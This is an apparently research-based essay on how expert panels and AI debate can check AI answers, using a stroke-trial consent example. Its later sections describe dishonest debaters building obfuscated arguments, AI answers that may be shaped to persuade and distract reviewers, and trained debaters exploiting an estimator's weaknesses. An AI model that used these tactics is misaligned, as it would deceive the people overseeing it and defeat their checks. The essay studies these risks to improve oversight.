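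The overseer still has to find out how reliable each specialist is. The mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model does this for specialists who estimate quantities, such as how long a trial will take to recruit patients. Besides the questions that matter, the specialists answer test questions from their field. They don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or will learn them later. The specialists give ranges as well as best guesses, and the method scores them on two things.

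Statistical accuracy measures how plausible a specialist's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. Suppose a specialist gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth. If the probabilities were right, three or more ranges would miss about 7% of the time, so three misses are unlucky but believable. Seven or more would miss only about once in 110,000 times, so a specialist with seven misses was almost certainly overconfident.

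Information measures how concentrated the estimates are compared with a broad background distribution. A specialist who says recruitment will take between one month and fifty years is very likely to be right, but the range is too wide to be much help.

If *A* is a specialist's statistical accuracy, *I* is their information score and *c* is a cutoff, the weight before rescaling is

*w* = *A* × *I* if *A* ≥ *c*, and *w* = 0 otherwise.

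The overseer divides each weight by the total and takes the weighted average of the specialists' probability distributions. For example, suppose the cutoff is 0.05, and three specialists have accuracies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001 and information scores of 1, 2 and 3. Their weights before division are 0.5, 0.8 and 0, so the first two specialists receive 38% and 62% of the total. The third is the most precise but receives nothing because the tests showed that its precision was unjustified. In practice, the overseer uses the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score.

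Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies from between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. Using the same questions to set and test the weights favors performance weighting, so they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen with probability 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

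These wins were scored by multiplying accuracy by information. On new questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about 75% as statistically accurate. An overseer who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth might therefore prefer equal weights. In one study, on San Diego, equal weights did better on new questions no matter how many questions were used to set the weights. Cooke helped test his own method, and he and Colson acknowledge that other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions.

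The case for testing specialists at all is stronger. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. A developer who plans to use the same specialists for thousands of judgements can probably justify the effort of testing them, although Hanea and Nane warn in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method is fairly demanding.

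Cooke's scores are useful for comparing neurologists with each other, but not for weighting a neurologist against a lawyer, because the two answer different questions. Legal sub-questions also seldom have numerical answers that become known later.

### Joining the work of separate panels

When one group estimates the therapeutic window and another estimates how fast the hospital reaches relatives, the overseer has to connect their results instead of averaging them. Leonelli and Smith studied this problem for nuclear emergencies, where the overall assessment depends on models from several fields. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) cites their warning that naively joining panels' results can lead to the wrong decision.

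Suppose that in the stroke trial, the drug can still help half the patients for six hours after they arrive, and the other half for only one hour. The hospital reaches half of the relatives within half an hour and the other half after three hours. On average, patients have three and a half hours and the hospital takes one and three-quarter hours to reach relatives, so waiting for consent looks feasible.

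If the time a patient has left is unrelated to how long it takes to reach a relative, the hospital reaches a relative in time for 75% of patients. But people who live alone may arrive late and also have relatives who are hard to reach. If the patients with one hour left are exactly those whose relatives take three hours to reach, the figure falls to 50%. If they are exactly those whose relatives can be reached quickly, it rises to 100%. Both panels' figures are correct in all three cases, and neither panel can tell from its own data which case it is in.

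*Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) develops a way to join panels' results into a coherent whole. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) summarises the conditions for this approach. In plain terms, they include the following:

- The panels agree which quantities are irrelevant to which others. In the stroke trial, they would have to discuss whether the time a patient has left tells them anything about how fast relatives arrive.
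- Each panel defers to the others on their subjects and adopts their models, reasoning and estimates.
- Everyone agrees in advance on the general form of the values used to compare options, including whether one benefit matters more or less depending on another.
- The person who decides can adopt every panel's beliefs about its own subject as her own without contradicting herself.

The second condition is the kind of deference that resolves the conflict over expert rights. The first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because agreeing that two things are unrelated takes some knowledge of both. The overseer can make this easier by asking each panel to report separate figures for the same groups of patients, such as those who live alone.

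### How one shared mistake limits every panel

Adding specialists helps only if they make different mistakes. Three neurologists who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its errors, and three who ask the same AI assistant may all believe the same false statement.

Suppose the assistant misleads every specialist on the same 5% of conditions. On the rest, the specialists make independent mistakes, and each is still right 90% of the time overall. An overseer who tests them one at a time would see nothing unusual. The table shows how often the majority is right about one condition, and how often it is right about all four if the assistant's errors on different conditions are independent.

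| Specialists on each condition | One condition, independent mistakes | One condition, shared errors | Four conditions, independent mistakes | Four conditions, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 90% | 66% | 66% |
| Three | 97.2% | 94.2% | 89% | 79% |
| Five | 99.1% | 94.9% | 97% | 81% |
| As many as the overseer likes | Almost 100% | At most 95% | Almost 100% | At most 81% |

Going from three specialists to five still helps a good deal if their mistakes are independent, but hardly at all if they share an assistant. If a single wrong fact, such as a mistaken therapeutic window, spoils 5% of whole cases instead of separate conditions, a panel of any size can get at most 95% of verdicts right.

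The errors are more dangerous when they all favour approval. That could easily happen if the assistant is the same model that wrote the answer, because it may repeat its mistake when a specialist asks about it. If the specialists' errors are independent, the overseer can make the chance of approving an answer with one false condition as small as they like by using larger panels. But if in 5% of cases the assistant persuades every specialist to accept the false condition, that chance levels off at about 5% as the panels grow.

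It is therefore worth having at least one specialist on each condition work without the assistant and from different sources. If she is right 90% of the time, she will object to nine in ten of the false conditions that the assistant persuades the others to accept. Two misled colleagues could outvote her under majority rule, so her objection should trigger a review. She will also object to at least one condition in about a third of correct answers, and somebody needs time to look into those objections.

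## When specialists should confer

A voting rule can only combine what specialists already think. Suppose that in the stroke trial, the neurologist knows that the drug works almost as well after three hours as after one, and the statistician knows that the hospital reaches most relatives within two hours. Together, these facts suggest that doctors may have time to ask a relative for consent before giving the drug, but specialists who report separately may never connect them. If the specialists meet, they might see the connection within minutes, or they might spend an hour discussing what they all already knew.

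An overseer can choose how much contact to allow between specialists. With sealed judgements, specialists report without seeing each other's views. In a written exchange, they read each other's reasons and may revise their own. In a live meeting, they talk. More contact helps specialists share facts across fields, but it also makes it easier for a confident colleague to sway the others.

### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

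Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, tasks where a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Stasser and Titus ran the original experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each profile was neutral.

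In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. Between them, the members of each of these groups had read all eight good points, so they could have put together the full picture by talking.

| What members read | Groups | Members who preferred A before talking | Members who preferred A afterwards | Groups that chose A |
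|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18 | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Parts that made B look best | 21 | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Parts that split support between B and C | 17 | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 15 chose A, compared with 7 of the 38 that had to pool their facts, so the odds of choosing A were about 22 times as high with full information. Discussion slightly reduced support for A among members of the groups with partial information. The seven of these groups that chose A each had at least two members who favoured him before the discussion.

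Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact independently mentions it with probability *p*, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 30%, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the groups with partial information remembered more good points about the winner, most of which every member had read beforehand.

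The students wrote down their private preferences before they talked, so keeping a private record doesn't make people share facts. The experimenters also warned them that others might have different information, but the warning was evidently not enough. However, the students had to hand back the descriptions and argue from memory, which a panel can easily avoid.

Later studies support the main finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 of them in 2012 and, as *Consilience* (2026) summarises their results, found that groups discussed substantially more shared than unshared information, and were significantly less likely to find the right answer when they had to pool facts than when every member had all the facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The amount of unshared information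 they discussed affected the quality of their decision, but the amount of shared information did not.

Even a complete exchange of facts may not be enough, because people judge new facts in light of what they already believe. Researchers estimated from two experiments that almost half of all groups would still choose wrongly if members shared every relevant fact. A neurologist who has already decided the trial is lawful may hear that relatives arrive within two hours and conclude that the records are unreliable.

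### What makes people share more

The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement helps groups bring out unshared facts. A blog summary of the research, *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, lists it among the things that help. But Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C, both wrong answers, to do better, and those groups did not.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* found in one experiment that groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preference, made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the facts that everyone shares point more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a panel most needs help.

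Whether panel members know each other also matters. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that, in a murder-mystery-style task, groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member held some critical clues alone. Strangers tended to add up their existing opinions, whereas familiar groups pooled information. This gives an overseer a reason to keep the same panel over many cases, although colleagues who know each other well may come to share mistakes.

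The easiest remedy is to ask people, before the meeting, to recall what they know, which makes them more likely to mention facts that only they know. A specialist could do this in writing in ten minutes.

### Whether AI agents confer any better

An overseer could try to avoid these problems by giving each specialist's report to a separate AI agent and letting the agents talk. Researchers have begun to test such groups on hidden profiles. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes tasks that a single agent can solve with all the facts but that no agent can solve with only its own share. Since one agent can do the reasoning when it has all the facts, a group's failure comes from how its members interact.

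HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), draws partly on the earlier studies with people. According to *Consilience*, groups of language models fail on these tasks in many of the same ways people do, and adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better results.

A simpler approach, suggested by the design of these tests, is to give one agent all the reports and ask it which facts bear on each other. The agent would then have a full-information task, on which both people and models do much better. But it can use only facts that somebody wrote down, and if the same model produced the original answer, it may miss the same connection again.

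### What medicine shows about agreement and accuracy

Hospitals have let specialists confer for decades, and researchers have studied the results closely in lung medicine. Many diseases that scar or inflame the lungs look alike, so a clinician, a radiologist and a pathologist often meet to agree on a diagnosis. Flaherty, King and colleagues (2004), in *Idiopathic interstitial pneumonia*, gave seven such specialists information about 58 patients one step at a time, and asked for a diagnosis and confidence level at each step. The specialists agreed more as the review went on, but this may be partly because they were receiving more information as well as talking, and people can also agree on a wrong diagnosis.

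It is more informative to see whether separate teams reach the same diagnosis. *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion*, a review of such meetings, describes the largest comparison, in which Walsh and colleagues gave seven teams the same 70 patients. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often two teams agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

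The teams' preferred diagnoses had a kappa of 0.50, which corresponds to agreement on 60% of patients if chance alone would produce agreement on 20%. On a weighted kappa, which gives credit for similar estimates of likelihood, the teams scored 0.71 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease with no known cause, but only 0.29 for hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an inflammation caused by inhaled substances. Conferring therefore produced fairly consistent answers when a disease had clear criteria, but when it didn't, a patient's diagnosis depended on which team made it.

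The teams were also more confident than their members, giving 77% of their pulmonary fibrosis diagnoses with high confidence, compared with 65% for clinicians and 66% for radiologists working alone. The added confidence is useful only if the diagnoses are also more accurate, which is hard to establish because doctors judge accuracy against the team's own diagnosis. Jo, Corte and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the interstitial lung disease multidisciplinary meeting*, call these meetings the current gold standard but point out that bias could enter at any step and that there was no agreement on who should attend or how to run them.

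Walsh and colleagues avoided this problem by using survival. Pulmonary fibrosis usually has a worse outlook than the diseases it resembles, so a more accurate diagnosis should separate patients more clearly by how long they live. The team's diagnosis separated them better than the clinician's in five of the seven teams, and better than the radiologist's in four. The advantage was not statistically significant. If meetings made no difference and the teams' results were independent, the team's diagnosis would do better than the clinician's in five or more of the seven teams about 23% of the time.

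Meetings change diagnoses. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that discussion produced a diagnosis in 80% of cases where the referring doctors had none, and changed it in 41% of the others. The changed diagnoses were not necessarily more accurate than the originals.

A correct diagnosis improves a patient's outcome only if it leads to better treatment. Keating, Landrum and colleagues (2013), in *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care*, surveyed 138 medical centres for American veterans about whether they had tumour boards, where specialists meet to discuss cancer cases. They then compared centres with and without boards on 27 measures. Seaman (2012), in *Tumor boards may add little to VA cancer care*, reports that the two groups differed on seven measures, and not always in favour of the centres with boards. Only one difference remained significant after Keating and colleagues corrected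 for the number of measures tested. They found little association between tumour boards and either the quality of care or survival.

The study compared centres, not patients whose cases a board did or didn't discuss, so it could easily have missed a benefit in the difficult cases. Keating and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect may depend on how a board works and who sits on it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a panel helps just because it meets.

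### What the courts learned from two expert panels

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two federal judges appointed neutral scientists to assess the evidence and set very different rules about contact. In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) compared the two approaches for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

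| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology, biochemistry | Immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology, toxicology |
| Contact between members | Some divided up overlapping topics; nobody exchanged reports | Free to talk and write to each other |
| Result | Four separate reports with some inconsistent views | One report that all four signed, with a chapter by each, followed by videotaped testimony |
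| Lawsuits involved | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time | About four months | Over three years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $940,000, plus at least $1.16 million for lawyers to represent the experts |

In Oregon, three of the judge's four advisers found little scientific support for the women's experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, generally thought that the women's epidemiologists had used accepted reasoning and methods. The judge decided that the four reports pointed to essentially the same conclusion, and he excluded the epidemiological evidence on other grounds. Several of the women's lawyers thought he had contradicted his own adviser.

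The inconsistency may have come from the judge's questions, which covered both methods and conclusions. The advisers found the relationship between the two confusing. An accepted method can still fail to support a particular conclusion, so the epidemiologist and the others may not have disagreed. A written exchange might have cleared this up. Without one, a judge with no training in any of the four sciences had to reconcile them.

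The national panel produced a clearer answer. Each member reviewed the evidence in their own field, and they agreed that there was no reliable scientific basis for concluding that the implants caused the diseases. They said open communication was essential to writing a joint report. Lawsuits continued to settle at about the same rate, but claims about these diseases lost value, and other courts cited the findings when they excluded expert testimony.

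It is less clear that conferring made the answer more accurate. Later independent reviews supported both panels, so the cheap sealed reports had supported the same conclusion. Conversation also did not account for most of the extra cost. The national panel had to produce testimony for use across the country, which involved lawyers, long questioning and a search for conflicts of interest. Most members thought firmer deadlines would have cut the work to a year.

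Free discussion also left some gaps between fields. Panel members suggested several times that they needed a polymer chemist, but the chemist reported only after they had finished, apparently too late to influence them. One member worried that nobody could assess the neurological tests in some of the studies. A lawyer for the women objected that the scientists had applied their own standard of proof, which was stricter than the civil law's test of whether a claim is more likely true than not. If he was right, four scientists could all agree and still have answered a different question from the court's.

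Australian courts use joint expert evidence, a procedure that falls between those of the two panels. The experts for each side first write their own reports, then confer without the lawyers and prepare a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. At the hearing, they give evidence together and answer questions from the judge, the lawyers and sometimes each other. The joint statement lets the court concentrate on real disagreements, and an expert may hesitate to exaggerate in front of another expert who would notice. A defence lawyer in the implant litigation similarly observed that the parties' own experts became more candid when they spoke before the panel.

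These sessions usually bring together experts from the same or closely related fields, so they suit a dispute between two neurologists better than a gap between neurology and law. The separate reports and the written list of disagreements are the most useful parts for a cross-field panel to borrow.

### A procedure for conferring

Sealed judgements suit sub-questions that belong to one field, because colleagues from other fields can add pressure but little knowledge. Written exchange works well when one specialist needs a fact or definition from another, and it leaves a record. Meetings are best kept for joint sub-questions, which need two fields at once and often take several rounds of explanation.

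A rough example shows why specialists should discuss only the joint sub-questions. Suppose the AI system's answer contains one mistake, which is equally likely to affect any of the stroke trial's twenty sub-questions. Fifteen belong to one field or to the panel as a whole, and five are joint. Sealed judgement catches 90% of mistakes in the fifteen but only 20% in the five. Discussion raises the rate for the joint sub-questions to 60%, but lowers it for the others to 85% because specialists sometimes give way to confident colleagues. The panel then has a 72.5% chance of catching the mistake if it never confers, about 79% if it discusses everything and 82.5% if it discusses only the joint sub-questions. These rates are invented, but discussing only the joint sub-questions works best whenever discussion helps with those and does some harm elsewhere.

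The whole procedure could run as follows:

1. Before reading the AI system's answer, each specialist lists the facts from their field that could matter to the decision, including any that nobody asked about.
2. Each then reads the answer and privately records a verdict and a probability on their own sub-questions, along with an overall view of the answer.
3. The overseer circulates the facts and reasons but holds back the verdicts. Specialists may ask each other questions in writing.
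4. The specialists meet to discuss the joint sub-questions, with the documents in front of them. They start with facts that only one person listed, and each explains the other's half of the problem before they discuss a verdict.
5. Everyone privately records a final verdict, what changed and why.
6. The overseer compares the two sets of verdicts and looks into any change that has no good reason behind it.

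Private verdicts are meant to let the overseer see afterwards whether the meeting changed minds through facts or through pressure. They won't make people share what they know, as the students' experience shows, so the lists of facts and the order of discussion have to bring out unshared information.

In the stroke trial, the record might look like this:

| Specialist and claim | Before | After | Reason given | What the overseer does |
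|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist: doctors must give the drug before consent is feasible | 90% | 30% | The hospital reaches most relatives within two hours | Accepts the change and checks the hospital's records |
| Lawyer: the same claim | 80% | 30% | The drug works almost as well after three hours as after one | Accepts it if the lawyer can explain why this matters legally |
| Statistician: a new trial is necessary | 40% | 80% | "The others seemed sure" | Keeps the earlier figure and asks another statistician |

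The statistician's change of verdict is a warning sign even though the claim was not on the agenda. People can influence each other on anything that comes up in a meeting, so the earlier verdict needs to be on file.

Keeping records can also discourage specialists from speaking openly. The national implant panel learned late that its members had to hand over their notes, even comments in the margins of articles. One member became reluctant to consult colleagues after discovering that the lawyers had received the names of two she had contacted. An overseer should say at the start what will go on file and who will read it, or specialists may keep their doubts to themselves.

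### How far this carries over to reviewing AI answers

The hidden-profile experiments mostly used facts that anyone could understand. Once a student mentioned that a candidate had a good idea about dormitories, the others knew what it meant. A lawyer who hears how a drug's benefit declines over time may not see why the decline matters, so pooling facts is probably harder for a cross-field panel. But specialists know which colleague to ask about which field, whereas the students knew only that others in their group might have different information. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

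The number of answers is a bigger obstacle. If three specialists spent an hour discussing each of 10,000 AI answers, they would need 30,000 hours between them. The implant panel suggests that long discussion is reasonable when its result applies to many cases. The panel cost about $2.1 million including the lawyers, but that was less than $80 for each of the 27,000 lawsuits. A developer can likewise justify a long discussion of a question that recurs in thousands of answers, such as when an existing treatment counts as "unsatisfactory", and then give single judges the agreed range of cases. For the remaining answers, the panel could confer on a random sample and on those where sealed judgements conflict. The random sample is needed because in a hidden profile the members can all agree on the wrong answer before they meet.

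Unlike a lung scan, an AI system's answer contains arguments for its conclusion, and training may have rewarded the system for persuading the people who judge it. Every specialist reads the answer, so its contents become shared information, and the experiments suggest that the panel will then spend most of its meeting on the points the system raised. A system could benefit from this without intending to deceive, if training favoured answers whose prominent reasons kept reviewers busy.

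The courts are a closer comparison than the hospitals because the parties in the implant litigation wanted to persuade the panel, and they gave it more than 35 feet of documents. The scientists also searched the literature themselves and rarely found anything the parties had not provided. But the parties were opponents, so each had a reason to include what the other left out. A panel that reviews a single AI answer has no opposing side to supply missing evidence. Its members therefore need to list their own facts before they read the answer, and they should keep the system out of the meeting except to answer specific questions in writing, with replies that everyone can see.

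## Using debate between AIs to choose what the specialists check

In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. When a panel reviews a single answer, no one argues the other side, and debate adds an AI that does. Debate can also save experts time, because the AIs narrow their argument until a specialist has only one claim to check.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. One AI system, the defender, supports an answer with several sub-claims. Another, the critic, attacks the one that looks weakest. The defender supports it with further sub-claims, the critic picks one of those, and they continue until they disagree about something a person can check directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic objects to one function in a long piece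 of code, then to one step in that function, until the only disagreement is about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

If every claim has five sub-claims and the argument is four levels deep, the argument rests on 5⁴, or 625, end claims. Specialists would need about 104 hours to check them all at ten minutes each, but with a debate they only have to check one.

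### The stroke trial as a debate

The AI system has answered that the hospital may enrol unconscious stroke patients. A debate about that answer might go like this:

1. The defender gives five sub-claims. One is that doctors must give the drug before a representative could feasibly consent, and the critic attacks it.
2. The defender supports this with five more, including that the hospital seldom reaches an authorised representative while the drug still works. The critic attacks that one and accepts the claims about the drug.
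3. The defender cites last year's records, in which staff reached a representative within six hours for only one patient in ten. The critic disputes the figure.
4. The defender replies, among other things, that the hospital's log shows when staff first spoke to each representative. The critic says it shows when the representative signed a form at the hospital, often hours after the first phone call.

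A statistician can settle this by comparing the log with the phone records. If the critic is right, the figure of one in ten is wrong, and the defender has not shown that the condition holds. Because the trial needs every condition to hold, the answer fails unless the defender finds a better argument.

If the defender is right about the log, the overseer learns less. The panel has checked only one of the 625 end claims, and her confidence in the rest depends on how good the critic is at finding flaws. Suppose half of the AI system's answers are correct, and the critic never wins against a correct one. If the critic exposes 90% of wrong answers, an answer that survives is correct with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If it exposes only 30%, the probability is 59%, only slightly higher than the 50% before the debate.

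The critic can also point out omissions, such as unfavourable studies that the answer doesn't cite. But a critic that is a copy of the defender may overlook whatever the defender overlooked.

### What the judge has to recognise

Debate assumes that the honest side, the system arguing for the right answer, can find the flaw in a wrong one. It also assumes that the judge can tell whether a set of sub-claims supports the claim above it.

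That is hard because every sub-claim can be true while the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims with a misleading overall implication. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, but none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore had each round include a question about which answer its claims support, and the honest debater can choose to argue about that question instead.

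In the stroke trial, answering this question often requires knowledge of two fields. For example, one of the joint sub-questions is whether the drug's window and the hospital's contact times mean that doctors "must" act before consent is feasible. Another round of debate may clarify it, but somebody still has to understand both the law and the medicine.

A tree with five branches and four levels has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 joining steps, where sub-claims combine to support a claim, and a single debate passes through four of them. Steps near the bottom usually involve only one field, such as whether a log entry shows the time of a phone call, while those near the top combine medicine and law. A realistic debate about the trial might therefore need one specialist for the end claim and a pair of specialists for one or two joining steps. This is far less work than checking the whole tree, but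 if the overseer skips the joining steps, a defender can win with true sub-claims that don't support the claim above them.

A defender can also gain an advantage by using a word such as "representative" in different senses at different steps. Barnes and Christiano address this with cross-examination, in which the overseer saves a copy of the AI system at the time it makes a statement, and the critic can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved to, so it can't choose the meaning that would most help the defender.

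### When neither side can find the error

Barnes and Christiano doubted that debate could check very large arguments at all because of a more serious difficulty, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the error is.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two sub-claims, that there is no factor below some value *X* and that there is none above it. At least one is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing these ranges into smaller ones, and almost every range that a judge checks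 will contain no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They worried more about the physics problems, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. A debater could build a dishonest argument by repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. Honest arguments were also long. In partly worked-out examples, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for an end claim was about 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

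The same thing could happen in the stroke trial. Suppose the claim that recruitment would take twenty years without the waiver is based on separate figures from 125 hospitals. A national registry shows that their total is wrong, but neither AI system knows which hospital's figure is wrong. If the critic picks one, a statistician will probably find that it is correct. The critic could cite the registry instead, but the defender can reply that the registry's calculation contains an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, each of which allegedly contains a mistake that nobody can locate.

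If only one end claim is false, a critic that attacks at random finds it in one of every 625 debates on average. Over 100 independent debates, the critic has only about a 15% chance of finding it.

Specialists' knowledge can make this worse. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. For example, a neurologist may doubt an argument about dosing because it resembles others that failed, but be unable to identify the false step. If the debate only rewards pointing out specific errors, her doubt won't count.

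One response is to have the debaters write out the whole argument, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) requires. This method removes the original proposal's assumption that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of computing steps. But the full argument must be short enough to write down, whereas an ordinary debate expands only the branches the critic attacks.

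### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, keeps the narrowing argument but changes the critic's job. The critic becomes an estimator, which says how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The defender becomes a prover, which has to show that those probabilities are wrong. It works like this:

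1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely that answer is to be right.
2. The prover divides the answer into sub-claims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

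In each round the prover receives

*w* × *a* × (*v* − *p*),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion, and *a* is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, *v* is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, a computer draws "true" or "false" for each sub-claim according to the estimator's own probabilities, and *v* records whether the main claim would then hold. This catches an estimator whose probabilities don't fit together. The weight *w* usually grows from round to round, so the person's verdict counts most.

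Suppose the prover offers five sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each has an 80% chance of being true but that they can't all be true, so the answer is wrong. The prover now has to find an error in those estimates. If it picks a sub-claim at random, says 80% is too low and has a person check the claim, it gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

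Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. But their bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 8<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a step. This factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and more than a billion billion for twenty, so somebody would have to group the stroke trial's twenty sub-questions into smaller sets.

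An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable. A step is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead requires five conditions to hold, a 5% chance of error in each can add up to a 25% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so *ρ* is 5. With twenty conditions, *ρ* is 20, the highest it can be for an argument with twenty parts.

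*ρ* also determines how much training the method needs. A critic that attacks at random needs about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to find one flaw in a tree with *d* levels. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to get a useful signal. With four levels, five branches at each step and a *ρ* of 2, the random critic needs roughly 625 debates and prover-estimator debate needs roughly 16. But if all five parts must be true at every step, *ρ* is 5 and the advantage disappears.

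This is a problem for questions like the stroke trial, whose legal test fails if any condition does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims may fall into two groups, exact ones, such as mathematical proofs, which a computer would check in Lean, and uncertain ones, which would go to debate. Legal tests like this one fit neither group well, because they depend on every condition but include some that no computer can verify, such as whether a treatment is "unsatisfactory".

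An honest estimator can still defeat an unstable argument, so a prover can't use one to get a wrong answer accepted. However, the method also rejects right answers for which the prover has no stable argument. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so we can conclude little from it about a particular trial.

Nobody has shown how often real arguments are stable, or that ordinary training will lead the two systems to the strategies the theory describes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also assumes good human input, which a panel provides only if the right specialist judges the last claim. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in a July 2026 revision. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a post by an outsider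 who had not had the argument checked, argues that the early version also assumed each sub-claim had independent pieces of supporting evidence, which the method cannot verify.

An early attempt to train such a system failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters debate questions about long texts, while larger models judged the final claims. They report that the systems settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. They may be right, but we can't infer from such a small model how a capable one would behave. Their setup also differs from the contest that the theorem covers, because they trained the estimator on correct labels for the sub-claims.

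### Who judged the experiments, and what they lacked

Most experiments have used simpler debates, without a long tree of sub-claims. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't make people significantly more accurate on hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judges couldn't see. Debates between skilled people helped the judges more than a single adviser did, but debates between GPT-4 models didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters, again with a text hidden from the judges. Other researchers that year found smaller and less consistent benefits when AI judges could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude that some of debate's early success came from revealing hidden evidence rather than from better checking.

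A lawyer on a cross-field panel can't confirm a neurologist's reading of a clinical trial the way a debate judge can easily confirm a quotation from a hidden story.

Two newer studies used human judges: *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The second also tested AI judges, as did Elasky and colleagues. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to train another model.

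| Study | Who judged | What the judges lacked | Without an opponent | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | Expertise in COVID-19 research | 60.0% right | 70.1% right |
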